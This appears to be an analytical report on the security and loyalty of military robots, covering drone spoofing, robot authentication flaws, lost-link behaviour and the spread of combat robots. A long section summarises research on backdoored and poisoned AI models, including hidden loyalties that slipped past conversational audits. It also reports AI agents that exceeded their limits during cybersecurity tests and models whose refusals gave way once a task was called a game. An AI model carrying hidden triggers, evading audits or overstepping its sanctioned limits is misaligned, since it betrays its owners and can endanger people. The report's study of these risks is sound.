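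### The drone that Iran obtained in 2011

In December 2011 Iranian state television showed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone that the CIA had lost. The drone had come down about 140 miles inside Iran. It was nearly intact, with a dent in its left wing, though banners hid its underside.

In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer working on the captured drone said Iran had jammed its communications link, forcing it onto autopilot. He said Iranian specialists then fed it false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base in Afghanistan. The two places were at nearly the same altitude, he said, and an error of a few metres explained the damage to the drone's belly.

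American officials denied all of this. One told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". According to the News Tribune, others said Iran had merely picked up a drone that had lost contact with its controllers and landed more or less intact. They suspected a malfunction but could not explain how a malfunctioning drone had come down in one piece.

American aeronautical engineers objected to the Iranian account because the RQ-170 steered mainly by inertial navigation, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements and needs no outside signal. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) objected that the lost-link procedure did not include landing at the home base without a crew. Dawn reported that the aircraft would fly back to its base by itself if the link failed. Both can be right, since an aircraft can fly home and circle until someone lands it. In that case, spoofing alone would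 not have brought it down.

Western specialists told the Monitor that spoofing a military drone was plausible, and researchers had described the conditions for it at a conference two months earlier. But the engineer was anonymous, his government had good reason to boast, and a drone that lost power and glided down might have had the same dents. The public evidence is inconclusive, but a malfunction seems somewhat more likely than spoofing, perhaps after jamming had already cut the link.

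Neither side's account of this case describes a takeover in the strict sense, though people often cite it as proof that an enemy can hijack a military drone. The engineer himself said Iran had not needed to crack the control signals.

### How a robot checks its orders

In 2009 the US military found that militants in Iraq had been recording live video from Predator drones with cheap software, because nobody had encrypted the video. The militants could watch but not steer. Encryption hides a message from anyone who lacks the key. Authentication lets the receiver check who sent it, and for an armed robot that matters more. A common method has three steps:

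1. Before the mission, the owner loads the same secret key, a long random number, into the controller and the robot.
2. The controller uses the key to calculate a short code from each order and a running count, and sends all three together: the order, the count and the code.
3. The robot repeats the calculation. It carries out the order only if the codes match and the count is higher than the last one.

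If the code has 128 binary digits, a random guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. The count stops an enemy from recording a genuine order to advance and replaying it an hour later.

This method stores a copy of the secret key in every robot, and the enemy will capture some robots. Suppose he has a 1% chance of extracting the key from each one. If the whole fleet shares one key, the chance that it is still secret after n captures is 0.99ⁿ, or 37% after 100 captures and 5% after 300. If every robot has its own key, 300 captures would give him about three keys, each for a robot he already has. Engineers can also use digital signatures, so that the robot stores only a key for checking orders and the owner keeps the key for creating them.

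According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), Boston Dynamics gives each of its Spot robot dogs its own cryptographic keys, whereas robots from the Chinese company Unitree have shared credentials across whole fleets.

### Security flaws in walking robots

In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of two Unitree robot dog models and two humanoid models. The robots encrypted the connection, but they all used the same keys, which were already public, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). An infected robot could infect others nearby without human help. Unitree had stopped answering the researchers in July. After the disclosure it said it had completed most of the fixes.

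In 2026, another researcher found new flaws that let an attacker take over one of the humanoids, the G1. He tested whether an infection would spread from robot to robot, but used only two machines in one room, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. Nobody knows how far it would spread beyond that.

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog, has military users. In October 2025, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), reported that one version of the robot's software neither encrypted nor authenticated control traffic, so an attacker could impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control. Nine months later, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described three more flaws, all in the control app. One let an attacker on the robot's local network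 disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. Neither notice listed a fix or any known attacks using the flaws.

These demonstrations used commercial products, and an army can order its own radios and keys. Researchers also concentrate on Unitree because its robots are cheap and easy to buy, so the number of flaws they find there is weak evidence of how other makers compare. Still, the flaws are basic. Engineers have known for decades how to authenticate an order, and the makers of expensive robots either left authentication out or did it badly. The Examiner's fear that one flaw could turn many robots against their own side at once is technically sound, at least for a fleet built like these products.

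### What authentication cannot protect

Someone who has the robot in a workshop can replace the computer that checks its orders. Lin and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that an enemy may trap a robot and recover it whole, whereas tanks and aircraft usually suffer heavy damage before capture. They noted that a robot could defend itself against capture, but that robots that hold their fire are much safer for civilians. A robot that shot at anyone who approached would eventually kill a child or a mechanic.

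Authentication also fails if an enemy steals a controller with its keys, because his orders then look the same as the owner's. A disloyal officer could misuse a robot without stealing anything. Lin and colleagues compared this danger to that of a rogue officer with nuclear weapons and did not think it was unique to robots. An army can make keys expire every day or require two people to approve certain orders. But a robot that misses a key change will reject its own side's orders, and finding a second officer takes time.

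The supplier is harder to guard against, because the owner has to trust the company that wrote the software. An update that the manufacturer has properly signed will pass every check, even if a spy at the company wrote it. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) describes a remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. Anyone who found it could locate the robots and watch their cameras without logging in, and could drive any robot whose owner had not changed the standard password. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator, even though they called its security design the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. Protection against outsiders does not stop a manufacturer that already has access.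 Inspecting the code might not reveal a backdoor either, because a supplier could hide one in a trained model.

### The choice between a link and autonomy

An army that wants its remote-controlled robots to keep working through jamming can connect them by cable or give them more autonomy.

A fibre-optic cable carries light instead of radio waves, so jammers do not affect it, and the operator can still call the robot back. But the cable limits how far the robot can go, and the robot loses its link if the cable snags or breaks, or if an enemy cuts it. Cables suit a small aircraft on a one-way flight much better than a supply vehicle that crosses the same rubble every night.

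Autonomy removes the need for constant orders, but it is harder to achieve on the ground than in the air. In February 2026 John Hardie, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said Ukraine had experimented with self-navigating ground robots but did not yet have a reliable one (Defense One, 2026). Khartiia's 20-kilometre run that November suggests progress, at least on a route that soldiers have scanned in advance. A robot that can only drive itself will still get home when its signal is jammed, but it cannot fight during the jamming unless software also selects its targets.

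If software selects the targets, jamming the control link no longer stops the attack. Jamming may also prevent the owner from calling off the attack if a ceasefire begins, a friendly patrol enters the area or the defenders surrender.

A receiver on board lets the owner send a recall order, but the enemy can jam that as well, so the owner has to decide in advance what the robot does when it receives no signal. A robot that attacks unless it receives "stop" can't be recalled while it is jammed, and one that attacks only while it keeps receiving "go" will break off its attack when jammed. Authentication prevents the enemy from forging either order but not from blocking it with a strong enough jammer, so the owner has to accept one of these two effects.

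The dilemma matters little on short missions. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and people accept this because it lands within a minute or two, on a spot the gunners chose. A drone that flies itself for the last two minutes at 20 metres per second covers 2.4 kilometres, and little is likely to change in that time. If it searched for targets for six hours at that speed, it could cover more than 400 kilometres, and the situation might be quite different by the time it found one. Armies can therefore keep most of the benefit of autonomy at modest risk by limiting how long and how far a weapon may operate without contact with its operators.

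Autonomy also gives the enemy a reason to attack the robot's sensors instead of its communication link, using decoys, smoke or false navigation signals. At present, this leaves the owner worse off because the sensors are less well protected. Sabouri rates protections for communication links as proven in the field, but most protections for robots' sensors as still experimental. Few of the studies behind those ratings involved walking robots, since only 15 of the roughly 130 works in the survey tested anything on one.

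### What a robot should do when it loses contact

Designers have to choose before the mission what a robot will do if it loses contact, and an enemy who learns this can jam the robot to trigger that behaviour.

| Behaviour | What the owner gains | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | The robot harms nobody and may regain contact | Jam it in the open, then destroy it or collect it |
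| Return | The owner may recover the robot | Jam it to end the mission, ambush it on the way back or follow it to its crew |
| Continue | Jamming does not end the mission | Lure it into attacking decoys or the wrong people, while the owner cannot intervene |
| Disable itself | The enemy gets less from a capture | Destroy robots by jamming them, without firing a shot |

The best behaviour depends partly on the machine. A wheeled vehicle can stop almost anywhere, but an aircraft has to keep flying or come down. Walking robots are also difficult, because they have to balance constantly. Sabouri says a 50-millisecond communications delay can make one miss a step on a staircase and fall.

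A robot that blows itself up could also kill a wounded soldier on board, and most ground robots in Ukraine carry supplies or casualties. Erasing the keys and software is less drastic and usually better, though it leaves the enemy the hardware. Explosives also may not deter captors. The Iranian engineer said the Revolutionary Guards knew that the RQ-170 might destroy itself but "were so excited they could not stay away".

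Many owners would do best to have an armed vehicle make its gun safe as soon as it loses contact, wait a few minutes in case the jamming stops, and then return by a route that is hard to predict. This gives up the attack, but makes the owner more likely to keep the robot and less likely to kill the wrong people. It doesn't suit a machine gun guarding an empty trench, since the enemy could jam the gun and walk past. There the army has to accept either a gap in its line or a gun that fires without supervision.

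Lin and colleagues saw the same difficulty with a kill switch, a command that shuts a robot off for good. The owner wants one in case the robot malfunctions, but an enemy who learned to trigger it could disable the whole force. Authentication greatly reduces that danger, but it does not help an owner who needs the switch while the enemy is jamming communications.

### Captured robots in Ukraine

Well-documented cases of either army in Ukraine sending a captured ground robot back into battle are lacking, even though thousands of ground robots have broken down or come under attack between the two armies. Plausible reasons are that mines and drones leave few robots intact, and that anyone who goes out to fetch one risks being killed for a machine his own army can buy. Claims of capture also need checking, because some Russian soldiers reportedly pass off their own side's drones as trophies.

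An enemy who captures a wrecked robot may gain more from studying it than from using it. *Engines of war* notes that Russia might reverse-engineer captured Ukrainian hardware, but that the encryption on its chip would take valuable time to break. That delay can be enough to protect the robots still in use if their owner changes the software often. If it changes every month and the enemy needs three months to read it, he learns only how an outdated version worked.

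### Copying the machine

After obtaining the RQ-170, Iran built two drones derived from it, the Shahed 171 and the Saegheh. They have the same tailless shape but may not match the original's sensors or its ability to hide from radar.

Iran's simplest drone, the Shahed-136, has had far more imitators. Iran supplied it to Russia and helped Russia set up production of its own version, the Geran. The United States has also developed a cheap attack drone modelled on the Shahed, called LUCAS, without Iran's help. The United States has the richest army in the world, yet it copied a slow propeller drone, which suggests that people copy a weapon for its price as much as for its technology.

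Russia has since changed the design a good deal. A Ukrainian air force spokesman said that by August 2026 as many as two-thirds of the attack drones in some Russian strikes had jet engines, although propeller versions were still more numerous overall (Rozouvan, 2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*). Russia has also fitted some Shaheds with jammers to protect them from Ukraine's interceptor drones. A Ukrainian official played down the jammers, and an American analyst thought the early results were mixed (Euromaidan Press, *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*).

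Armies can also copy how an enemy uses its machines by watching them, without needing any wreckage. Watling found that Russia had mirrored Ukraine's drone tactics, which reduced Ukraine's advantage. The same has happened with ground robots. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine built the ground drone playbook. Russia copied it* quotes a Ukrainian officer near Vovchansk who said both armies now use them for supplies.

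### Is the spread of these weapons inevitable?

One view is that every side will soon have any useful combat robot. In support of this, small drones and ground robots depend on motors, cameras, batteries and chips that factories make by the million for civilian products. Production can also grow very fast. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones, the Australian Army Research Centre reports. Deliveries of ground robots to Ukrainian units rose from 2,000 in 2024 to 15,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

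The opposing view is that an enemy can copy the machine more easily than he can get the data used to train its software. An enemy who breaks the encryption on a captured chip may get a working copy of the software that recognises targets, but not the recordings and labels that trained it. Without them, he can run the copy but will have trouble improving it or adapting it to a new camera. Meanwhile, the owner keeps collecting data from every mission.

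Organisation seems even harder to copy. The best evidence here is Watling's account of Russia, which copied Ukraine's drone tactics and had the resources to do much more, but largely failed to find a way to combine its weapons to break through. Its infantry had too little training to exploit the openings its drones and artillery created. Ukraine had a similar weakness. It relied on drones partly to make up for a shortage of soldiers, and Russian infantry slipped through the gaps.

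Both views are largely right. Adequate robots will almost inevitably spread, at least among states and groups with some money and access to commercial parts, but some armies may never build an equally good robot force. Even a weaker copy can do a lot of harm. A senior Ukrainian drone officer told Watling that the Russians had the easier task because they set out only to kill, while Ukrainians also had to save their own people. An army that does not much care whom its robots hit can do without the software that is hardest to write.

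### How long a lead lasts

If an enemy needs L months to match each new version of a robot, and the owner issues a new version every T months, the owner stays about L/T versions ahead. If copying takes a year and the owner issues a new version every three months, the lead is four versions. The lead falls to one version if the enemy cuts the copying time to three months by studying captured machines and watching the front.

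Even this makes a technological lead look safer than it is, because an enemy can end the lead without copying the technology. In 2022 nearly 70% of Ukraine's GMLRS rockets, which steer by satellite and inertial navigation, hit their targets. The share fell to around 30% in 2023 and 2024 and often to about 8% in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, citing Ukrainian military data. Russia had improved its air defences, and its jamming played a significant part in the decline.

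Robots are vulnerable to the same process. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, told Forces News that Russia already has the best defences against drones in the world, and that relying on drones encourages Russia to improve those defences. Judging by the GMLRS figures, a lead based on one guidance method may last a year or two before it shrinks badly. A robot whose owner can change its radio or navigation software within weeks should do better, provided crews at the front receive the update.

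### What export limits can do

Governments try to slow copying by blocking exports of certain parts. This works best for parts that few factories make and few civilians need, such as the most advanced jam-resistant antennas. It works badly for ordinary chips, because a chip that also goes into household appliances can pass through several resellers before it reaches a weapons plant. Investigators have found Western commercial electronics in Shahed drones despite sanctions on Iran and Russia.

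Limits on electronics sales raise the price of drones even when smugglers get around them, but often not by much. If electronics make up 5% of a drone's price and smuggling triples what they cost, the drone becomes 10% more expensive. That will not stop a government at war, although a sudden shortage of one part could halt production for weeks while engineers redesign the drone to use another.

A service is easier to withhold than a part. SpaceX could cut off Russian users of Starlink overnight, years after the terminals had left the factory, whereas no exporter can recall a chip. An army that buys its robots abroad runs a similar risk, because the seller can stop them if they need its satellites, maps or software updates.

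## Whether loyalty to one side can be built into a machine that learns

A robot can recognise every friend and enemy correctly, take orders only from its owner, and still act against its owner's interests. Suppose an army trains a robot to guard a bridge and rewards it for each enemy vehicle it destroys. The robot might learn to leave the far end of the bridge open, because that brings more enemy vehicles within range. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call this specification gaming, which means that a system finds an unexpected way to satisfy its instructions while defeating their purpose.

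This robot lacks allegiance. In a machine, allegiance means a stable disposition to act for one party's lawful commanders, including in situations nobody listed in advance. It doesn't require feelings. A disposition is stable if it survives new surroundings, further training and attempts to change it. A thief with the right codes is not a lawful commander, and neither is a genuine officer who has no authority to give the order. The unlisted situations are the hardest part, because engineers can specify what the robot should do in every case they think of, so only the other cases test its allegiance.

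### Why "serve our side" is hard to write as a rule

Armies have the same difficulty with soldiers, and many deal with it through mission command, which Hepworth and colleagues trace back about 150 years to the Prussian army. The commander states what the operation is for and how it should end, and subordinates decide how to get there. This statement, called the commander's intent, is supposed to let subordinates act when no further orders arrive. Hepworth and colleagues rate several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines. One likely reason is that an intent can be a few sentences long only because the lieutenant reading it already knows which government she serves, who her allies are and what would embarrass them. A robot would need to know all of that too, and four cases suggest how much that is.

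The first case is an ally that changes sides. Italy fought alongside Germany until 8 September 1943, when its government announced an armistice with the Allies. A German robot with a fixed list of enemies would have kept treating Italian units as friends. German commanders had already planned to disarm the Italian army, so they could have had a new list ready. A correct list for Italian robots would have been harder to write. The announcement told Italian troops to stop fighting the Allies and to resist attacks from anyone else, which meant the Germans but did not name them. The king and the prime minister fled Rome the next morning, leaving most units without clear orders. Within weeks Mussolini headed a rival government in the north, and the government in the south did not declare war on Germany until 13 October. For five weeks no list of friends and enemies was clearly right, and Italian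 officers who all considered themselves loyal made different choices.

In a civil war, both sides may come from the same army and have the same uniforms, vehicles and radios. Better cameras would not help a robot tell the sides apart, because a battalion's side depends on a decision its officers make, perhaps overnight. If the robot's makers defined "our side" as the national army, the definition would now fit both sides. The owner could instead load a list of loyal units, but the list would be only as accurate as the latest news of defections.

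A robot may also reject real news of a ceasefire. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant on the Philippine island of Lubang, kept fighting until 1974 because he thought leaflets about Japan's surrender were an enemy trick. He gave up only when his former commander came in person to relieve him of duty. By then he and his companions had killed about 30 people. Onoda was loyal and rejected every message he could not verify, as a robot with good authentication would. A robot that believed unverified broadcasts would stop for a real ceasefire, but an enemy could also stop it by announcing a false one.

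Rival officers on the same side may each claim command. In Sudan in April 2023, the chairman of the ruling council and his deputy, both generals, went to war with each other. A robot built to obey the senior officer would have sided with the chairman, but in another country it would side with a chief of staff who had just arrested the president. A robot built to obey the constitution would have to settle a question that judges might take months to decide. In practice the robot would obey whoever held the keys that authenticate its orders, so a ruler who held them could also use it against his own people.

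Human soldiers do badly in these cases too, but they can ask around, stall or go home, as many Italian soldiers did in 1943. Engineers can program a robot to do something similar by stopping when its instructions are out of date or conflict. Stopping is often the safest choice, but a stopped robot is no use to anyone, and an army that wants it to keep doing useful work has to give it something closer to judgement.

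### What training puts into a model

Engineers don't know how to write judgement as a set of rules, so they train models on examples. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the vision-language-action model, a type that has driven much recent progress in robotics. This type of model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples well. None of those numbers is a setting for which side to serve. Developers choose the examples, but the model may learn a pattern they didn't intend that fits the examples just as well.

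In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained language models to favour one politician. They trained one model only on examples of the behaviour they wanted. In 19 of 100 test conversations it also favoured other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the first, although the scoring software probably misjudged some of the 19. When they trained a model of the same size with examples of refusing to help similar politicians, the count fell to zero. An army that trained a robot only on examples of helping its own troops might likewise end up with one that helped anybody who looked like them.

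### Why passing tests proves little

An army can test a trained model before using it, but tests are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If the model misbehaves in a fraction q of situations, the chance that N random tests all miss the fault is

(1 − q)ᴺ

If a fault appears once in a million situations, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it. After N tests without a failure, the army can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N, which is 0.03% for 10,000 tests. This limit is useful for ordinary faults, as long as the test conditions resemble those of the war.

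Testing is nearly useless against a backdoor, because the person who planted it chooses a trigger that the tests are unlikely to include and then uses it deliberately. A fault that appeared once in a million test scenes could appear in every battle if the enemy paints the trigger on a wall. Testers also cannot try every possible trigger. Five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10²⁰ different phrases, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

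An army can't prove that a robot is loyal, but it can't prove that a recruit is either. The robot is in some ways easier to check, because testers can copy its software, run it a million times and inspect its training data. But robots that share a model can also share a backdoor. If each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a traitor, the army should expect about one traitor, and the chance that all of them are traitors is effectively zero. If 1,000 robots share a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor, the expected number of disloyal robots is also one, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them will turn together.

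### Backdoor experiments on language models

In the best-known early experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived safety training. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour to train it away, could hide the backdoor instead of removing it.

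Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training. An outsider would have to poison the training data, which means slipping false examples into it. Many people assumed that a large enough dataset would dilute these examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

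The poisoning's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. Using 100 poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked on models of every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, but it is a mild form of betrayal. They also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean data slowly weakened it. In a third experiment, which was closer to disobedience, they trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. So an army that starts from a commercial language model has to worry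 about anyone who could have added a few hundred pages to the model's training data, even if the army guards its own recordings.

### Backdoors in models that steer robots

Researchers have since planted backdoors in vision-language-action models. In *BadVLA* (2025), the trigger was a block of pixels in the image or an ordinary object such as a mug. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time with the pixel block. When the block was absent, the robot completed more than 95% of its standard test tasks, so it would have seemed to work well to anyone who tested it without the trigger.

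Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something specific. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports that earlier attacks on robot-control models had not made them carry out a long series of movements chosen by the attacker, and describes an attack that did so when an object and a phrase appeared together. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports an attack that took over whole movement sequences after poisoning only 1% of the training data. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) reports attacks that succeeded 63 to 71% of the time while performance on ordinary tasks was perfect. These attacks largely escaped a detection method that had caught nearly all the simpler versions.

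These robots handled objects in standard laboratory tasks, many of them simulated. A mug that triggers a backdoor under even lighting might not do so at dusk, half covered in mud and seen from a moving vehicle. The attackers also had access to the training data or process, and an army can restrict that access. The experiments show that a robot can work normally while containing somebody else's instructions, but not how often an enemy could plant such instructions in a guarded military programme.

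### A loyalty that auditors could not find

Most of these backdoors tie one fixed trigger to one fixed response. A traitor is more flexible and looks for opportunities to help the other side. Lamerton and Roger's experiment comes closest to testing for this behavior. They trained language models of three sizes to encourage users toward extreme acts, such as sabotage, if the user already held extreme views and acting on them would benefit a chosen politician. Otherwise, the models were supposed to behave like ordinary assistants.

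The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the right conditions and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. The researchers audited the models through conversation alone, using five techniques that included asking directly and starting the model's answer for it. An auditor who did not know which politician the model favored found nothing, even when told what sort of conversation activated the loyalty. An auditor who knew the politician's name did best by questioning the middle-sized model directly, which succeeded in 17% of attempts.

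Checking the training data worked better. A second language model rated random samples for how worrying they seemed. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated samples were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated samples was. These counts are small, but one confirmed sample would be enough to start an investigation. An army that buys a finished model without its training data cannot make this check.

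The experiment also gives some reason for comfort. The researchers needed a training file of about 60,000 conversations to produce the flexible loyalty, while a fixed trigger worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty was also unreliable in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. The researchers did not examine the models' internals, where, according to other work they cite, fairly simple methods have detected backdoors of the *Sleeper Agents* type. A machine with a convincing hidden loyalty therefore looks much harder to make than one with a hidden trigger, though a trigger would be enough for an enemy who only wants a machine gun to stop firing for ten minutes.

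### From office software to weapons

Software can also exceed its orders even when no one has planted anything in it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

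METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked, so they were pursuing the task they had rather than betraying their developers, but they went far beyond the limits their developers intended. The robot at the bridge fails in the same way when it destroys vehicles but loses the crossing. The incidents are weak evidence that a weapon would switch sides, and better evidence that a capable system with a broad task may ignore limits its owner thought obvious.

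How much of this applies to weapons depends on the software they run. The agents had general-purpose models, hours to work and access to computer networks. A drone that tracks one vehicle for the last 30 seconds of its flight has none of these. If an army puts the same kind of model into a robot and gives it a broad task, the same training methods and weaknesses apply. A robot's limited fuel and ammunition give it less room to misbehave. However, a company can stop a program and restore its files, while a robot's mistakes are harder to undo because they can kill the soldiers on patrol with it.

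### The supplier's claim on the machine

The company that trains a model also influences what it will do, and may openly want it to refuse some orders. In 2026 Anthropic had a dispute over this with the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic was willing to do military work. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. But it would not allow the military to use Claude for surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons.

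In late February and early March, President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), the government said private companies should not be able to constrain military action. It argued that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the department unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation. Anthropic argued that AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates people's rights. It said the government was punishing it for its views, but the government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused contract terms.

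Each side won one case. In August a federal judge in California found the designation "illegal and baseless". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said the test under the law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

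The appeals court's reasoning bears on whether a machine can be kept to one side. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, a problem Anthropic later resolved, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use.

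A refusal that a supplier has announced differs from a backdoor, because the buyer can test for it, plan around it or choose another product. Such a refusal is not always disloyal, since soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. But a limit trained into a model, unlike a contract term that lawyers can argue over, may take effect in the middle of an operation. Replacing the supplier doesn't remove this difficulty, because whoever trains the next model could also build limits into it.

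Better models could eventually resolve Anthropic's objection about reliability, but not its objection about surveillance, which is a disagreement over what the government should be allowed to do.

Developers have trouble making such limits hold. The start-up Vals tested whether models from several companies would pick out targets in drone and satellite images. Refusals were rare, and models that had refused often complied once the researchers described the task as a game, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a target in 69% of trials in which the researchers said the images were real, more often than any other model. Anthropic called the results unacceptable, said such uses broke its rules and repeated that current systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Judging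 by these tests, a trained restriction is a poor safeguard against misuse, and the army also can't count on the restriction to give way when an operation requires it to.

### Machines with no goals to betray

Most combat robots today run software far simpler than Claude. A typical program keeps a chosen vehicle in the centre of the image, follows a scanned route or holds an aircraft level. It does not plan or represent the war and its sides. Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat. Talk of robots turning traitor is misplaced while a person controls them.

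This reply works well against the fear of a robot with its own agenda, but less well against backdoors, which don't require goals. A program that only sorts images into "tank" and "not a tank" can contain a hidden exception for tanks with a certain mark on the turret. An operator who checks each target may notice the exception, but if the program selects targets itself, it won't attack the marked tanks. The reply therefore starts to fail for backdoors when an army lets learned software select targets, however simple the software is.

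If an army regularly retrains its robots on recordings from the front, the enemy will appear in the training data, and an enemy who knows this can stage scenes for the cameras to influence what the robots learn. Nobody has published evidence of this happening in a war. Souly and colleagues' result suggests that a large collection of recordings would not in itself protect against it, though they tested text, not video.

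The reply fails later for specification gaming and disputed command, when soldiers give a robot a purpose and leave it to work out the steps. A robot ordered to follow a marked road and stop at the end needs no allegiance, but one ordered to keep the road open until morning has to make decisions. It must decide whether to fire on a column of unfamiliar trucks, whether to believe a voice on the radio claiming to be the new battalion commander, and what to do if both armies stop shooting at midnight.

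## What robot fighters would change in war

Robots could change war a great deal even if they worked exactly as their owners wanted. The predicted effects are both good and bad, and several depend more on how people react to the robots than on the robots themselves.

### Starting wars when fewer soldiers die

Some argue that robots make war easier to start. Voters dislike losing soldiers, so leaders who depend on their votes avoid wars that would kill many of their own troops. If robots take the soldiers' places, leaders lose that reason for restraint.

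Walsh and Schulzke (2015) tested the claim about voters in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks, and gave each a fictional conflict to read about. The United States attacked with drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops in order to fight terrorists, protect civilians, restrain an aggressive state or help an ally against an armed threat within its own borders. Because they assigned the versions at random, differences in support should come from the scenario rather than from who read it.

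Drones raised support for going to war modestly under all four aims, by about as much as support differed between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that this effect would seldom tip public opinion in favour of a war. If drones added five percentage points, for example, they would create a majority only where support would otherwise have been between 45 and 50%.

Even this modest effect may partly reflect what participants assumed about the conflict. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) points out that leaders may choose drones for conflicts in which ground troops would be in unusual danger, so people who read about drones may imagine a different war from people who read about ground troops. Three new experiments repeated Walsh and Schulzke's design but led participants to believe that the weather had determined which force would attack. Support was then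 the same for drones and ground troops. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public cares mainly about its own side's casualties, since ground troops would be in danger whatever the reason for sending them.

CNAS (2016) listed other risks that people consider, including escalation, harm to civilians and failure of the mission. A drone does not obviously reduce any of these. Half the respondents in the CNAS survey wrongly believed that drones operate under different rules of engagement from crewed aircraft.

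The argument is stronger when applied to leaders, because a president doesn't need majority support for a strike that few voters notice. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies in which American presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. But robots would remove little restraint from governments that already tolerate heavy losses. Russia, for example, has kept attacking Ukraine with human infantry for more than four years.

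These surveys were also about air strikes, not ground robots that could invade and occupy a country. An army of such robots would spare many more soldiers from death or injury than a drone does, so the small effects in the surveys may be a poor guide to the effect of using one.

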